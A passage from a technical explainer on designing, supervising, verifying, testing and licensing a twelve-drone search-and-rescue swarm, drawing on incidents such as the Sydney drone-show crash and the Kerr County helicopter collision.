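The picture should show the object and enough of its surroundings to judge its size. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang suspect that prompting people to check the evidence works better than showing a confidence score, but they didn't test this. For example, the software could ask "Is this a person?" before showing its answer. This may take a few seconds longer, so it makes more sense for sightings that would redirect a ground team than for routine ones, such as deer.

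The display also needs to show how uncertain a drone's position is. If a drone was searching at 5 metres per second when it lost contact 20 seconds ago, it could now be anywhere within 100 metres of its last reported position. The map can show this as a circle whose radius grows by 5 metres every second, instead of leaving the drone's symbol in the same place. The circle would need to be larger if the drone might have sped up to fly home.

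If the map shades searched ground by image quality, it needs a separate shade for cells where the software couldn't judge the quality. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang found that people could correctly report roughly four details of what the drones were doing and why, so a short label such as "searched, trees hide stream" is probably better than a panel of camera settings. Operators could still see the settings by selecting the cell.

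### Handing over control

When an operator takes control of one drone, the other eleven still need supervision. Xu and colleagues limited manual control to one drone at a time while the rest continued autonomously. An early version of their display automatically zoomed in on the chosen drone, turned the map and followed it. This made taking over faster, but pilots lost their view of the wider mission, so the researchers replaced it with a gentler zoom. Pilots also had trouble selecting moving drones in crowded parts of the map. For the forest swarm, a fixed list of the twelve drones beside the map would make selection easier, and a small overview should stay visible during manual flight.

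Handing the whole swarm to another operator is harder. Suppose the handover takes five minutes, during which the drones flag about 15 sightings. Checking them at 15 seconds each takes 3 minutes 45 seconds, which leaves the outgoing operator 75 seconds to explain the search. If half the drones are on the ground for fresh batteries, only seven or eight sightings need checking, and the outgoing operator has about three minutes. The service could also have the incoming operator watch for ten minutes beforehand, so that the two can focus on discussing what the screen doesn't show.

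The outgoing operator should cover:

- ground that looks searched but may need another pass
- sightings and orders that are still waiting
- drones that have behaved oddly, even if they seem fine now
- what the incident commander plans to do next

After the outgoing operator's briefing, the incoming operator explains the situation back and says what they expect to happen in the next few minutes. This tests understanding better than asking whether everything is clear. Only one person should be able to command the swarm at a time, and the display should name that person, so that two people don't send conflicting orders or each assume the other is watching.

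A recording can help an operator catch up on what they missed. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* describes an experiment in which operators of several drones used either a short replay of recent events or a bookmarked timeline to recover from an interruption. When a new operator takes over in the forest, a timeline is probably more practical, because they can jump to the moment when drone 7 left the stream without replaying half an hour of flying.

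Operators should hand over before they are exhausted. The air-traffic students missed more when they were more tired than usual, so a rise in an operator's own fatigue rating is a reason to bring in a replacement, even if the search is going well.

### Practising taking control

Operators of a reliable swarm rarely get to practise on real failures. If one search in fifty includes a serious failure and an operator works on ten searches a year, that operator will see one about every five years, so training has to create them. None of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis exposed participants to failures during training, although other research has found that such exposure affects how people work with automation. Participants might have recovered poorly partly because they were poorly prepared.

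The failures in training should be varied and hard to predict. The software in the air-traffic experiment missed one conflict in five, so the students had good reason to stay alert, but a rescue operator who has just watched forty minutes of flawless flying has less. Some exercises should therefore run without a failure until late in the search, and others should contain none at all, so that operators don't learn to expect one.

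A useful set of exercises for the forest swarm would include:

1. A drone confidently reports a person who isn't there, with a plausible explanation and an unclear image.
2. The map shows the stream as searched, although trees hid most of it.
3. A battery alarm sounds just as another drone flags the walker.
4. A drone flies to the wrong cell, and the operator has to stop it, redirect it and then account for the other eleven.

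The operator should practise giving the actual commands, not just describe what they would do. Afterwards, the trainer can ask what the operator noticed and expected to happen, and compare the answers with the log. The trainer should treat stopping the wrong drone quickly as a different problem from stopping the right drone late.

These exercises also give the service its own figures for the time budget. The trainer records when the error became visible, when the operator noticed it, when they correctly described it and when the drone responded. The slow responses matter more than the average. If operators take 24 seconds on average but more than 50 seconds in one case out of ten, a drone at 12 metres per second will sometimes travel over 600 metres before it responds. The service should then slow the drone down, have it wait for approval or let it correct the error automatically.

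## Finding and containing failures of the swarm

A swarm can fail even if every drone works as designed, because a response that makes sense for one drone may do harm when the others respond the same way.

### How sensible rules go wrong in a group

| Failure | How local rules produce it | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Collision or congestion | Several drones head for the same place, and each keeps making way for the others | Drones hover or circle, and coverage stops growing |
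| Splitting or clustering | Drones ignore neighbours they can't sense, or the pull towards the group is too strong | Two separate groups, or a crowd over one cell |
| A false sighting that draws every drone | Each drone treats its neighbours' interest as a reason to look | The rest of the forest goes unsearched |
| A cell wrongly marked as searched | Drones copy one another's maps without checking the images | Often not at all |
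| Lost radio or satellite positioning | Claims lapse, or neighbours keep their distance from a place where the drone isn't | Duplicate searches, and strips that don't line up |
| Tampering | Drones accept any message in the right format | Marks or orders that nobody can account for |
| Conflict with a crewed aircraft | The spacing rules cover only members of the swarm | A helicopter arrives and the drones carry on |

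Flocking can split a group permanently. In the rules that Yadav and colleagues used for their simulated flock, cohesion pulls each drone only towards neighbours within a fixed distance. Suppose the forest drones can sense each other up to 300 metres away, and six of them pass on each side of a hill. Once the two halves are more than 300 metres apart, cohesion holds each half together but does nothing to reunite them. Giving cohesion more weight makes a split less likely but packs the drones more tightly. The separation rule may not offset this, because in this version a neighbour 1 metre away pushes no harder than one 10 metres away. That is harmless in a simulation, but real drones would need a push that grows as they get closer.

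Drones can also spend so much time avoiding each other that they get little else done. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of five robots fetching containers in a cloakroom 3.7 metres square. The robots were avoiding something more often than they were doing their tasks. The forest has far more room, but drones there could block one another around a single landing place, as the OFFSET vehicles did after a mass launch.

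The software will overestimate the chance that a false sighting is real if it counts each drone's detection as new evidence. Suppose a warm shape has a 1% chance of being the missing walker, and the software multiplies the odds by 4 each time a drone's detector labels it a person. One detection raises the chance to 4%, three raise it to 39% and five to 91%. But if one drone's detector mistakes a sun-warmed rock for a person, the same detector on the other drones probably will too, so the last four detections add very little evidence. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, an article in an Australian Army journal, warns more generally that errors can grow as they spread through a team whose members depend on one another.

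To spot these problems, the operator needs to see how fast the group covers new ground. Status lights for individual drones won't reveal them, because each drone is working normally. Twelve drones that each search a cell in 200 seconds should together finish 3.6 cells a minute. If the rate stays below 2 while all twelve are flying, they are probably jammed, clustered or diverted. The display can also count the drones within 100 metres of each other and the separate groups that have lost radio contact. None of these figures would reveal a cell wrongly marked as searched, and a drone that marked cells without examining them would even raise the coverage rate.

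### Why numbers do not guarantee resilience

Using twelve drones protects a search well against faults that affect each drone separately. If each drone independently has a 1% chance of failing per mission, the chance of losing all twelve is 0.01¹², or 1 in 10²⁴. A common-cause failure is a single fault or event that disables many drones at once. If there is also a 0.1% chance per mission of a common-cause failure that disables all twelve, the chance of losing them all rises to about 1 in 1,000.

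| Drones lost | Chance from separate faults | Chance from the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 11.4% | 0.1% |
| At least two | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| At least three | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| All twelve | Practically zero | 0.1% |

Separate faults cause most losses of one or two drones, so it is still worth having neighbours take over unfinished cells. But the shared fault is about five times as likely as losing three or more drones to separate faults. A service that flies 200 missions a year would lose the whole swarm to it about once in five years. Adding twelve drones of the same model wouldn't change that rate, nor would making each drone ten times less likely to fail on its own.

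The forest drones share satellite signals, a radio channel, a software version, the weather and perhaps a batch of batteries, so a single cause can disable several at once. Backup systems within one drone can also fail together. Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions*, propose two navigation channels per drone, each failing about once in 10,000 flight hours. If the failures are independent, the drone loses both channels about once in 100 million hours, which is within the target of one uncontrolled crash in 10 million hours. But if only 1% of failures had a cause that affected both channels, the drone would lose both about once in a million hours, ten times as often as the target allows.

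A weakness shared by all the drones can also make a search fail, even if every drone keeps flying. On the earlier assumptions, one sweep finds a person 63% of the time and two sweeps 86%. If there is a 20% chance that the detector cannot recognise this walker at all, perhaps because a foil blanket hides their body heat, those figures fall to 51% and 69%, and no number of sweeps can raise the chance of success above 80%. Adding a few drones with a different kind of camera might help more than adding a larger number of identical ones.

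### The drone-show failure in Sydney

On 25 May 2026, a light show of about 1,000 drones broke formation over Cockle Bay during the Vivid Sydney festival. Cove reports in *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash* that 89 drones came down, six of them on boardwalks and a bridge. Nobody was hurt. The organisers cancelled the remaining drone shows, and the Australian Transport Safety Bureau opened an investigation.

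If show drones failed independently 1% of the time, a fleet of 1,000 would lose about ten, and losing 89 would be practically impossible. Skymagic, the company that ran the show, blamed a shared cause, "an unforeseen change in the radio frequency environment" after take-off (DroneXL, 2026). It said the change made the drones' positions inaccurate and triggered their automatic failsafe procedures, and that the interference was not deliberate. This is the operator's own explanation, and it doesn't make clear how many drones fell out of control and how many came down because the failsafe required it.

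The failure is relevant to any group of drones that relies on the same signals. A radio check before take-off is not enough if conditions can change afterwards, and a fallback that is safe for one drone may not be safe for 89 at once. Mejias and Roberts (2026), in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work*, argue that industry and regulators focus far more on preventing failures than on what an aircraft does after one. After a failure, an autonomous aircraft may be damaged, and it has to find a landing place within reach that puts nobody at risk.

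The drones in the show followed paths that software had computed in advance, so the show can't be used to predict how a self-organising swarm would react. In the forest, a drone that was wrong about its own position would broadcast the wrong position. Its neighbours would then keep their distance from that place, so the error would disturb drones whose own positions were accurate. Neighbours could also help catch the error, for example by measuring their distance to the drone by radio and checking that against the position it reports.

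The forest swarm is also much more spread out than a light show. Twelve drones evenly spaced over 4 square kilometres are about 580 metres apart, so local interference might affect only two or three. A software fault or a problem with the satellite signal could still affect all twelve.

### The helicopter collision in Kerr County

On 7 July 2025, a drone and a military helicopter collided during the response to deadly floods in Kerr County, Texas. Testimony at a state hearing on 23 July established that the drone was an authorised search and rescue drone that had flown too high and stalled (DroneXL, 2025). The city of Kerrville had at first wrongly blamed a private drone flying illegally in closed airspace, and AVweb's *Drone Strikes Texas-Flood Rescue Helicopter Causing Forced Landing* repeated this account.

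The Kerr County Lead's *Drone strikes helicopter carrying Kerrville city officials during flood recovery*, written before the correction, reports that the collision happened at 250 feet (76 metres) and that authorised drones were limited to 150 feet (46 metres). If both figures are right, the drone was about 30 metres above that limit. The newspaper also reports damage to the helicopter's tail rotor, but a later post on AVweb's forum, *Drone Strikes Texas-Flood Rescue Helicopter*, denies this.

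According to the forum post, which is unofficial, a state trooper was flying the drone on an automated mapping mission, and it had begun to return home. If this is true, a safety function could have taken the drone into the helicopter's airspace, because many drones climb to a preset height before they fly home.

Closing airspace to outsiders does not separate the rescuers' own aircraft from each other. Rescue helicopters often fly low enough to encounter drones. The *Aviation Investigation Final Report* from the NTSB, the US accident investigator, describes a collision in Florida in December 2023 in which a small drone substantially damaged a helicopter approaching a landing zone at about 200 to 300 feet. In another collision that the NTSB investigated, the drone's pilot didn't know the aircraft had collided until investigators made contact. An operator supervising twelve drones could easily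 miss a collision too.

The forest swarm therefore needs warning well before a helicopter arrives. A drone 2 kilometres from its landing place takes almost 3 minutes to return at 12 metres per second. In that time, a helicopter flying at 50 metres per second covers more than 8 kilometres. The drones could descend to just above the treetops in seconds, but they would still be in the area, so the helicopter crew would have to agree to this beforehand.

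### A hazard analysis of "cell marked as searched"

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts with a loss that people want to prevent and works back to the control actions that could lead to it. *Digital Twins for Trust Building in Autonomous Drones through Dynamic Safety Evaluation* (2023) explains that STPA covers causes other than broken parts, such as wrong requirements and poor coordination between controllers. It therefore suits the search map well, because a cell can be falsely marked even when all the equipment works. However, STPA doesn't readily give the probability of a hazard.

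The choice of which losses to prevent affects the rest of a safety analysis. Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues use severity classes based on civil aviation, in which an uncontrolled crash is "hazardous" and failing to detect the person is "minor". Those classes are reasonable for approving an aircraft, but a rescue service that relies on them could end up with drones that don't crash but produce an unreliable map. *A Systems Approach for Eliciting Mission-Centric Security Requirements* (2017) is a better model. It applied a security version of STPA to a small military reconnaissance drone and treated missing information as a worse outcome than losing the drone, so protecting the video feed became the top priority.

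In the forest search, the loss is the walker's death because rescuers are looking elsewhere. The hazard is a map that marks ground as searched when nobody has usable images of it.

| Unsafe action | Possible cause | Constraint that prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| A drone marks a cell although trees hid the ground | The rule checks only that the drone flew over | The images must show enough of the ground at adequate resolution |
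| A drone marks the wrong cell | Its position is inaccurate | A drone may not mark cells while its position could be more than 10 metres out |
| A drone marks a cell before software has checked the images | The detector has crashed, and "no result" looks the same as "no person" | Every image needs a completed check |
| Other drones keep a mark after someone has found it to be false | Drones only add marks when they merge maps | Each mark carries the drone's number, the time and the evidence, and a withdrawal overrides it |

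The constraint on withdrawals matters because, under the simple map-sharing rule described earlier, one drone that still had the false mark would restore it on every other map.

False marks also distort the probabilities that guide the next search. Suppose the cells along the stream hold 15% of the probability, and the swarm sweeps the whole forest once without finding the walker. If the software assumes that it searched every cell equally well, it still gives the stream 15%. But if the cameras saw nothing of the ground there, the correct figure is:

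0.15 / (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.37) = 32%

The walker would then be twice as likely to be by the stream as the map suggests.

Under these constraints, drones can keep returning to cells that never qualify as searched, such as those where trees always hide the stream. After two failed attempts at a cell, the swarm should list it as ground that people need to search on foot.

### Safeguards and their side effects

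A geofence is a boundary that a drone's software will not let it cross. A 30-metre error in the drone's estimated position moves the boundary by 30 metres, so the service can draw the fence inside the real limit to allow for this. The service also has to decide what drones do at the fence, because they may collect along it if they just stop. Closing a corridor for a helicopter can also divide the swarm and cut the radio links between the two halves.

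Height separation prevents collisions even when the drones' horizontal position estimates are inaccurate, but the higher drones capture less detail. If twelve drones with the same camera flew in layers 5 metres apart, starting at 40 metres, the highest would be at 95 metres and its images would show less than half as much detail as those from the lowest. It would be better to reserve separate layers for drones crossing the forest and let those that are searching share one height. The layers should follow the ground, since a drone that holds its height above the take-off point could hit trees on a ridge.

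The minimum spacing between drones must allow for the time they need to detect and avoid a collision. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026), each drone calculates a box containing every position it could reach in the next 4 seconds and broadcasts it to the others. If two boxes overlap, the drones take avoiding action. On eight real drones, a check took about half a second, mostly because of the radio broadcast. In that time, two drones flying towards each other, each at 12 metres per second, get about 12 metres closer.

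Larger boxes are safer but cause more false alarms. In one example, two boxes overlapped when the computer had 1 millisecond to calculate them, but not when it had 50 milliseconds. In a crowded area, a drone that manoeuvres in response to a false alarm could come too close to a third drone.

Staggered returns prevent a queue at the landing place. If twelve drones take off together, their batteries run low at about the same time. If each landing takes a minute, the last drone waits 11 minutes in the air, almost half the life of a 25-minute battery. Launching one drone a minute avoids this and lengthens the search by about five and a half minutes, if the drones share out the work. But if every drone flies home after a minute without contact, a radio failure will bring them all back at once. Each drone therefore needs its own waiting place and landing time, stored on board.

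A limit of two drones per sighting keeps too many from gathering at one spot, but six simultaneous sightings could still occupy all twelve drones. A second limit could allow at most four drones to inspect sightings at any time, so that eight keep searching. A sighting of the missing walker might then have to wait while drones inspect two warm rocks, so the operator should be able to move a sighting to the front of the queue. The software should also treat agreement among identical detectors as roughly one piece of evidence, and give more weight to confirmation from a different sensor or viewing angle.

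A group stop is meant to contain a mass failure, but it can also cause one. Hovering drones use up their batteries and may block a helicopter, while drones that land immediately may end up in trees, so the operator needs separate orders to hold, descend and fly home. A forged stop order could also end a search. As a compromise, drones could obey a stop order from any verified member of the swarm but resume only when the operator orders it.

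Automatic responses to lost signals need the same care. Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues propose that a drone land when satellite positioning becomes poor and return to base when it loses radio contact. Positioning is often poor under trees, so the first rule could ground many working drones in a forest. Climbing a short way to regain the signal might be better, as long as the drone stays below the helicopters' airspace.

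One design puts the safety monitor on separate hardware so it keeps working if the swarm software freezes. The monitor also reports failed functions to the other drones so they can take over the work. The design is still a concept, and according to its calculations, the monitor would have to catch more than 99.91% of faults that threaten the flight.

Separate hardware can also limit tampering. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) points out that software safety layers are open to attack, and moves the last safeguard outside the digital system. Checking identities keeps unknown drones out of the swarm, but a genuine drone under an attacker's control could still send false marks. The swarm can limit the damage by rejecting a drone's impossible claims, such as having finished ten cells in a minute.

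### What mathematics can prove

As drones interact, they can produce emergent behaviour, which is group behaviour that nobody programmed directly. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) points out that tests cover only particular instances of it. Model checking is more thorough, because software examines every state that a mathematical model of the swarm can reach. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of drones. Twelve drones that can each be in any of 100 cells have 10²⁴ possible arrangements, even before the model includes their batteries, maps or messages. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) cites experiments in which checking detailed models was feasible only for fewer than four robots.

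Some properties can be verified without checking the whole swarm. Under Horaira's rule, each drone stays on its own side of a halfway line. The rule concerns two drones at a time, so the argument for it holds for any number of drones. That argument assumes that the drones know where their neighbours are, which was not the case in Sydney.

Mathematicians can also prove that certain local rules produce a particular result. *Provable Emergent Pattern Formation by a Swarm* (2018) shows how to check that simple robots will form a chosen pattern from any starting arrangement, without examining every state of the group. The method requires each robot to move only when its neighbours are still. Waiting for each other would be impractical for searching drones, and forming a pattern is a simpler goal than finding a person.

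*Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring* (Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues, 2017) examines robots that move between positions on a ring of any size. It proves that when the robots don't act in step, no program can correctly decide for every possible algorithm whether it is safe. A program can decide this if the robots do act in step, and for one class of algorithms even if they don't. Designers may therefore be able to make a swarm easier to verify by choosing simpler, more synchronised rules.

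The cloakroom study by Abeywickrama and colleagues shows why it helps to combine methods. They checked whether robots stayed out of an area in front of a fire exit. To keep their model small, they counted the robots in each state instead of following each robot, and they based the model's probabilities on simulations. The model, two kinds of simulation and five runs with real robots all showed that robots entered the area.

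The robots had no instruction to avoid the exit area, so it was unsurprising that they blocked it. In runs of 200 seconds, they blocked it for 46 seconds on average in the more realistic simulation and 73 seconds in the real trials. More than one robot was in the surrounding buffer zone for 11 seconds in the simulation and 44 in the real trials. Even a realistic simulation of five slow robots in a small room underestimated the problem, so a forest simulation could be much less accurate.

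### What AERoS asks for

Safety standards for robots usually cover individual machines. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, propose a process for the swarm as a whole. It has six stages, and developers return to earlier ones when they find a problem:

1. Define the swarm's task, surroundings and hazards.
2. Turn the hazards into measurable safety requirements for the group.
3. Decide what data and test conditions would give a fair picture.
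4. Design the individual rules and test the behaviour they produce.
5. Verify that behaviour against each requirement.
6. Put it on the real machines and test again, with a way to shut down the entire group.

At each stage, the developers also write down how the evidence supports their safety claims. Together, these arguments form the swarm's safety case.

The second stage of AERoS is probably the most useful for a rescue service. It involves setting requirements for normal operation, operation with faults and the worst acceptable case. In the cloakroom example, fewer than 10% of the robots must be standing still outside the delivery area at any time. If half the robots lose half their wheel motors, the number standing still must rise by less than 10%. Another safety requirement limits the operator's workload by allowing fewer than five robots to request help from a trained person at the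 same time.

The forest swarm might have requirements like these:

| Situation | Example requirement |
|---|---|
| No faults | Drones stay at least 10 metres apart, and at most four inspect sightings at once |
| Two drones fail | Other drones take over their cells within 5 minutes, and at most three drones ask the operator for help at once |
| All drones lose satellite positioning | No drone marks a cell as searched, and all are below the helicopters' airspace within 20 seconds |

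The drones can meet the height requirement without satellites if they measure height from air pressure. The numbers are only examples, and a rescue service would have to justify its own. In the cloakroom study, a safety engineer reviewed the requirements, and the researchers tested nearly all of them in simulation.

AERoS is still more of a guide than a proven method, because the 2023 paper doesn't take any swarm through the complete process and doesn't cover robots that learn. *Computing on the Fly* (2026) lists certifiable collective behaviour as an open challenge, partly because one drone's experience may change how the others behave in ways that are hard to predict. A rescue service can avoid that difficulty by not letting the drones learn during missions and repeating the safety checks whenever their software changes.

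## Testing the swarm and getting permission to fly it

A rescue service can test the forest swarm in five stages, starting with software alone and ending with a real search. Before the first stage, it should decide which results would stop the trials, because a team that has spent a year on a swarm will be tempted to excuse a bad flight.

| Stage | What is real | Example of a result that stops progress |
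|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The swarm's software | Two drones collide, or the map marks ground that no camera could see |
| Real and simulated drones together | Three drones and their radios | The real drones take much longer to stop or reply than the simulated ones |
| Closed site | All twelve drones | A drone crosses the boundary or ignores an order to stop |
| Exercise with rescue crews | The operators, the commander and the ground teams | Crews find fewer dummies with the swarm than with their usual methods |
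| Supervised use | The missing person | Someone turns up where the map claimed clear images of empty ground |

After a stop, the service fixes the fault and repeats the stage, though it may have to return to an earlier one. For example, if late messages cause two drones to nearly collide at the closed site, the service needs to add the same delays to the simulator before trusting its results again.

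### From the simulator to a closed site

The service can simulate thousands of searches, varying the walker's position, the wind, the radio range and the number of drones that fail. Software can count every false mark on the search map by comparing the map with what each simulated camera could see. In a real forest, someone would have to walk over the ground to check. But simulation is a poor test of how well the detector recognises a person through branches, and it can't reveal a type of fault that its programmers left out.

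In the second stage, three real drones might fly with nine simulated ones. All twelve exchange messages and appear on the operator's map. This tests the swarm against real radio delays, gusts and position errors, with only three aircraft that can hit anything. A digital twin, a simulated copy of real equipment, can help link the two groups. The University of Bristol built one for controlling a wildfire swarm, according to the University of Sheffield's *Tackling wildfires with AI and swarms of UAVs*.

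Flights that mix three real drones with nine simulated ones leave a lot untested. The real drones form only 3 pairs that could collide, compared with 66 in a swarm of twelve real drones. The simulated drones add no radio traffic unless transmitters on the ground send their messages.

At the closed site, all twelve drones fly over land where the service can keep people out. The team starts with two drones and adds more only after the current group size works. It also causes failures on purpose, by cutting a radio link, feeding one drone a false position or landing another in the middle of its strip. Someone outside the team hides heated dummies and sets out decoys, such as warm stones.

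The test should check whether the swarm finds as many dummies as its software predicts. The forest example assumes that one sweep has a 63% chance of finding a person, so one sweep should find about 19 of 30 dummies, and a missed dummy isn't necessarily a failure. If the prediction were right, the swarm would find 12 or fewer less than 1% of the time. A result that low would mean that the software overestimates the chance of finding someone, and the service shouldn't let it use those estimates to choose where to search next.

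### Rescue crews and real searches

An exercise with rescue crews tests the parts of a search that happen away from the operator's screen. For example, the incident commander may change the plan by radio, a ground team may want to cross the drones' landing area, or the operator may have to explain why four drones have left the ridge. Lancashire Fire and Rescue Service in England took part in an early trial of this kind, with a drone swarm designed for wildfires. The designers had consulted firefighters around the world.

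The fairest test compares the swarm with the service's ordinary drone crews. Both search similar patches of forest with the same number of hidden dummies, and the service counts everyone who takes part in each search. A swarm that finds as many dummies with four people as the usual crews do with twelve would be a clear improvement.

Supervised use is the last stage. At first, the swarm should add to the normal response without replacing any of it, so ground teams keep cells on their own search list even if the map shows them as searched. A second person watches the drones and can ground them all.

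Real searches provide poor evidence of how often a swarm misses people, because nobody knows where the missing person is during the search. If the swarm finds nothing and the person turns up outside the searched area, the rescue service learns about false alarms and workload but not about misses. If the person turns up inside it, they may have walked in after the drones left. The service therefore has to keep running exercises with dummies in known positions after it starts using the swarm on real searches.

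### What to record

The service should record the same six measures at every stage where possible: time to find the person, missed people, false alarms, workload, interventions and near misses.

The average time to find a dummy is misleading if the service counts only successful searches. Suppose one version of the swarm finds all ten dummies in an average of 20 minutes each, and another finds seven in an average of 15. The second looks faster, but it missed three dummies. A better measure is how many dummies each version finds within a fixed time, such as half an hour.

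The test team needs to define a near miss, for example as two drones less than 10 metres apart, and to identify the reason for each operator intervention. To do this, the team can replay the moment in the simulator without the operator's command. If the drone hits a tree in the replay, the intervention counts as a failure of the swarm. If nothing happens, the operator may have misread the display or not trusted the drone.

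Merritt and colleagues argue that evaluations should measure situation awareness, trust, coordination effort and how well people can review a mission afterwards, as well as task success. The team can measure trust by counting how often operators accept false sightings and reject true ones. To test the review, a colleague who missed the exercise could try to work out from the log, for example, who moved the drones east and why.

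A bad result doesn't always call for less autonomy:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Drones come too close to each other | Fly fewer drones or space them further apart, because a person would react too late |
| The map marks hidden ground as searched | A person confirms marks in that kind of terrain |
| Operators miss the deadline for stopping a bad plan | The swarm waits for approval |
| Operators approve bad plans | Improve the preview or reduce the operator's other work |
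| Operators often step in without need | Keep the level of autonomy and improve the display or the training |

### What 300 missions without a failure prove

Suppose the swarm completes 300 missions without a failure, which the service has defined as a crash, a flight outside the boundary or a false mark on the map. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a run is:

chance of no failures = (1 − p)³⁰⁰

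A swarm with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of flying 300 missions without a failure. A test of 300 missions with no failures therefore rules out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. A service that flies 200 missions a year could still have an average of up to two failures a year.

For large numbers of missions, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number flown:

| Missions without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible, at 95% confidence |
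|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If one mission fails, the service would need about 475 missions in total to support the same 1% claim. If it fixes the fault and leaves the failed mission out of the count, its figures will make the swarm look more reliable than the evidence supports.

The calculation also assumes that the missions are independent. Ten flights on the same calm afternoon share the weather, the operator and the satellite signal, so they tend to succeed or fail together. A common correction is:

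effective number = missions / (1 + (missions per day − 1) × correlation)

The correlation runs from 0, when flights on the same day have nothing in common, to 1, when they all turn out alike. With 300 missions flown ten a day and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number of missions is 107 and the limit rises to about 2.8%. The service cannot measure the correlation from a run without failures, so it has to assume a value or spread its flights over more days and places.

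The test missions must also resemble the rescues the swarm will fly. If only 20 of the 300 took place at night, testers can conclude at best that the failure rate at night is below 14%, however well the other 280 went.

A rare shared fault may never occur, even in a long trial. In the earlier example, each mission had a 0.1% chance of a fault that disables all twelve drones. At that rate, a trial of 300 missions would have a 74% chance of never including one.

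Simulated runs can't make up for a shortage of real missions. Ten thousand runs without a failure would put an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate in the simulator, but that limit doesn't cover faults missing from the simulator. The runs therefore can't be added to 30 real missions and counted as 10,030 missions. Simulation is more useful for finding faults and for choosing which conditions to fly in.

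Software changes also weaken the claim, because the 300 missions tested the old version. In a self-organising swarm, even a small change to one drone's rules can alter how the group behaves. Suppose the service flies 25 missions a month and updates the software every month. If each update restarts the count, the limit never gets below 11%. The engineers can argue that the old missions still count after a new icon is added to the map, but they don't count after a change to spacing, bidding or image detection. The service should use one version of the software for the whole trial. If the swarm uses a language model that runs on another company's computers, the contract needs to prevent that company from replacing the model without notice.

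A small test also gives only a rough estimate of how often a swarm misses people. A swarm that finds 27 of 30 dummies in plain view has missed 10% of them, but its true miss rate could be as high as 24%.

### What has flown for emergencies

The largest public test of autonomous emergency drones in 2026 took place near Nenana, Alaska, where three teams competed in the XPRIZE Wildfire final. XPRIZE's *Finals Testing Recap* (2026) says each system had to watch a large area for eight hours and find and put out up to three small fires without human intervention. To succeed, it had to put out a fire within ten minutes and ignore decoys such as barbecues and campfires. XPRIZE gives the area as 1,000 square kilometres, but University of Bristol's *Bristol robotics experts reach global $5M XPRIZE Wildfire finals in Alaska* gives 700.

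The University of Bristol co-led one of the teams, AURA Foresight. The team used cameras on raised platforms to look for smoke. Software estimated where the smoke came from, and a small drone carried a thermal camera and a laser rangefinder there to tell real fires from decoys. Coordination software then sent larger drones to drop water balloons. XPRIZE describes this software as managing a fleet, so the system may have been closer to a centrally tasked fleet than a self-organising swarm.

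In September, *Award for Bristol drones that target wildfires with autonomous response* (Attwood, 2026) reported that the swarm had won $500,000. The award was for detecting fires autonomously and within the ten-minute limit, according to Heliguy's *Transforming wildfire response with autonomous drone swarms*. Heliguy, which rented the team seven of its larger drones, doesn't report how many flew at once or how many people supervised them. Neither Heliguy nor XPRIZE reports that the swarm put out a test fire in time.

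Success at detecting fires also wouldn't show that a swarm could find the missing walker. Twelve drones like those in the forest example would need almost five days to pass over 1,000 square kilometres once. AURA Foresight could watch an area that large because smoke, unlike a person under trees, is visible from far away.

Another finalist, the defence company Anduril, missed its first two fires. With less than two hours of its trial left, the judges let it choose between withdrawing, demonstrating only its firefighting drones and trying again. It tried again. Demonstrating only the firefighting drones could have looked impressive on video, but it would have left out the part that had failed. Mouallem reports in *How to win an XPRIZE* that Anduril later received $2.2 million but nobody won the grand prize.

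Hidden targets, decoys and a full day of watching would also suit a rescue trial. The machines worked "without human intervention", but university volunteers stood beside the fires to put out any that the machines missed, and staff from a drone test range managed the airspace.

TechSpot's *Fire departments are testing autonomous drones that fight wildfires before crews even* (2026) describes a smaller system from Seneca, a San Francisco company. Five drones each carry about 45 kilograms of water or fire retardant and attack a fire one after another. Firefighters choose the destination and the areas to avoid but don't steer, and one technician refills the drones and changes their batteries. The headline refers to testing, but the article describes demonstrations and interest from fire services in California, Montana and Utah, with no results. Seneca aims to put out fires within 10 to 15 minutes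 of their discovery. Flying to a fire 8 kilometres away would take 10 of those minutes at the drones' average speed of about 48 kilometres an hour.

Real rescues look much simpler. Shiner (2026) reports in *Firefighters use drone to find injured person in woods* that on 5 October 2026, firefighters in Columbia, Missouri, used one drone to find a person lost in the woods during a medical emergency. The routine Norwegian searches that Huse describes also use one pilot per aircraft. There seems to be no public report of a self-organising swarm finding a missing person in a real emergency, though a small service could have done it without publicity.

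### Permission in the United States

Most small drones in the United States fly under Part 107, a set of rules from the FAA, the aviation regulator. These rules let a pilot fly only one drone at a time and require someone to keep it in sight. One operator with twelve drones spread over 4 square kilometres of forest would break both rules. The rescue service can ask the FAA to waive them, but it must show that the flights would still be safe. Public agencies can also apply to fly under a certificate of their own instead of Part 107.

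The FAA has a faster process with less paperwork for emergencies, but a rescue service can't run months of trials while someone is missing. It needs to have its test evidence, and preferably its permission, before an emergency happens.

Part 108, a proposed set of FAA rules, would make it routine to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight. The FAA published the proposal in August 2025, and a 2024 law gave it until 7 December 2026 to issue the final version. In *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, Ryan (2026) reports that the rule entered government review in July and was still there on 3 December. Until a final rule takes effect, a rescue swarm needs a waiver or a certificate. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, Badgi (2026) expects Part 108 to transform emergency response, among other uses, if the FAA gets the safety arrangements right.

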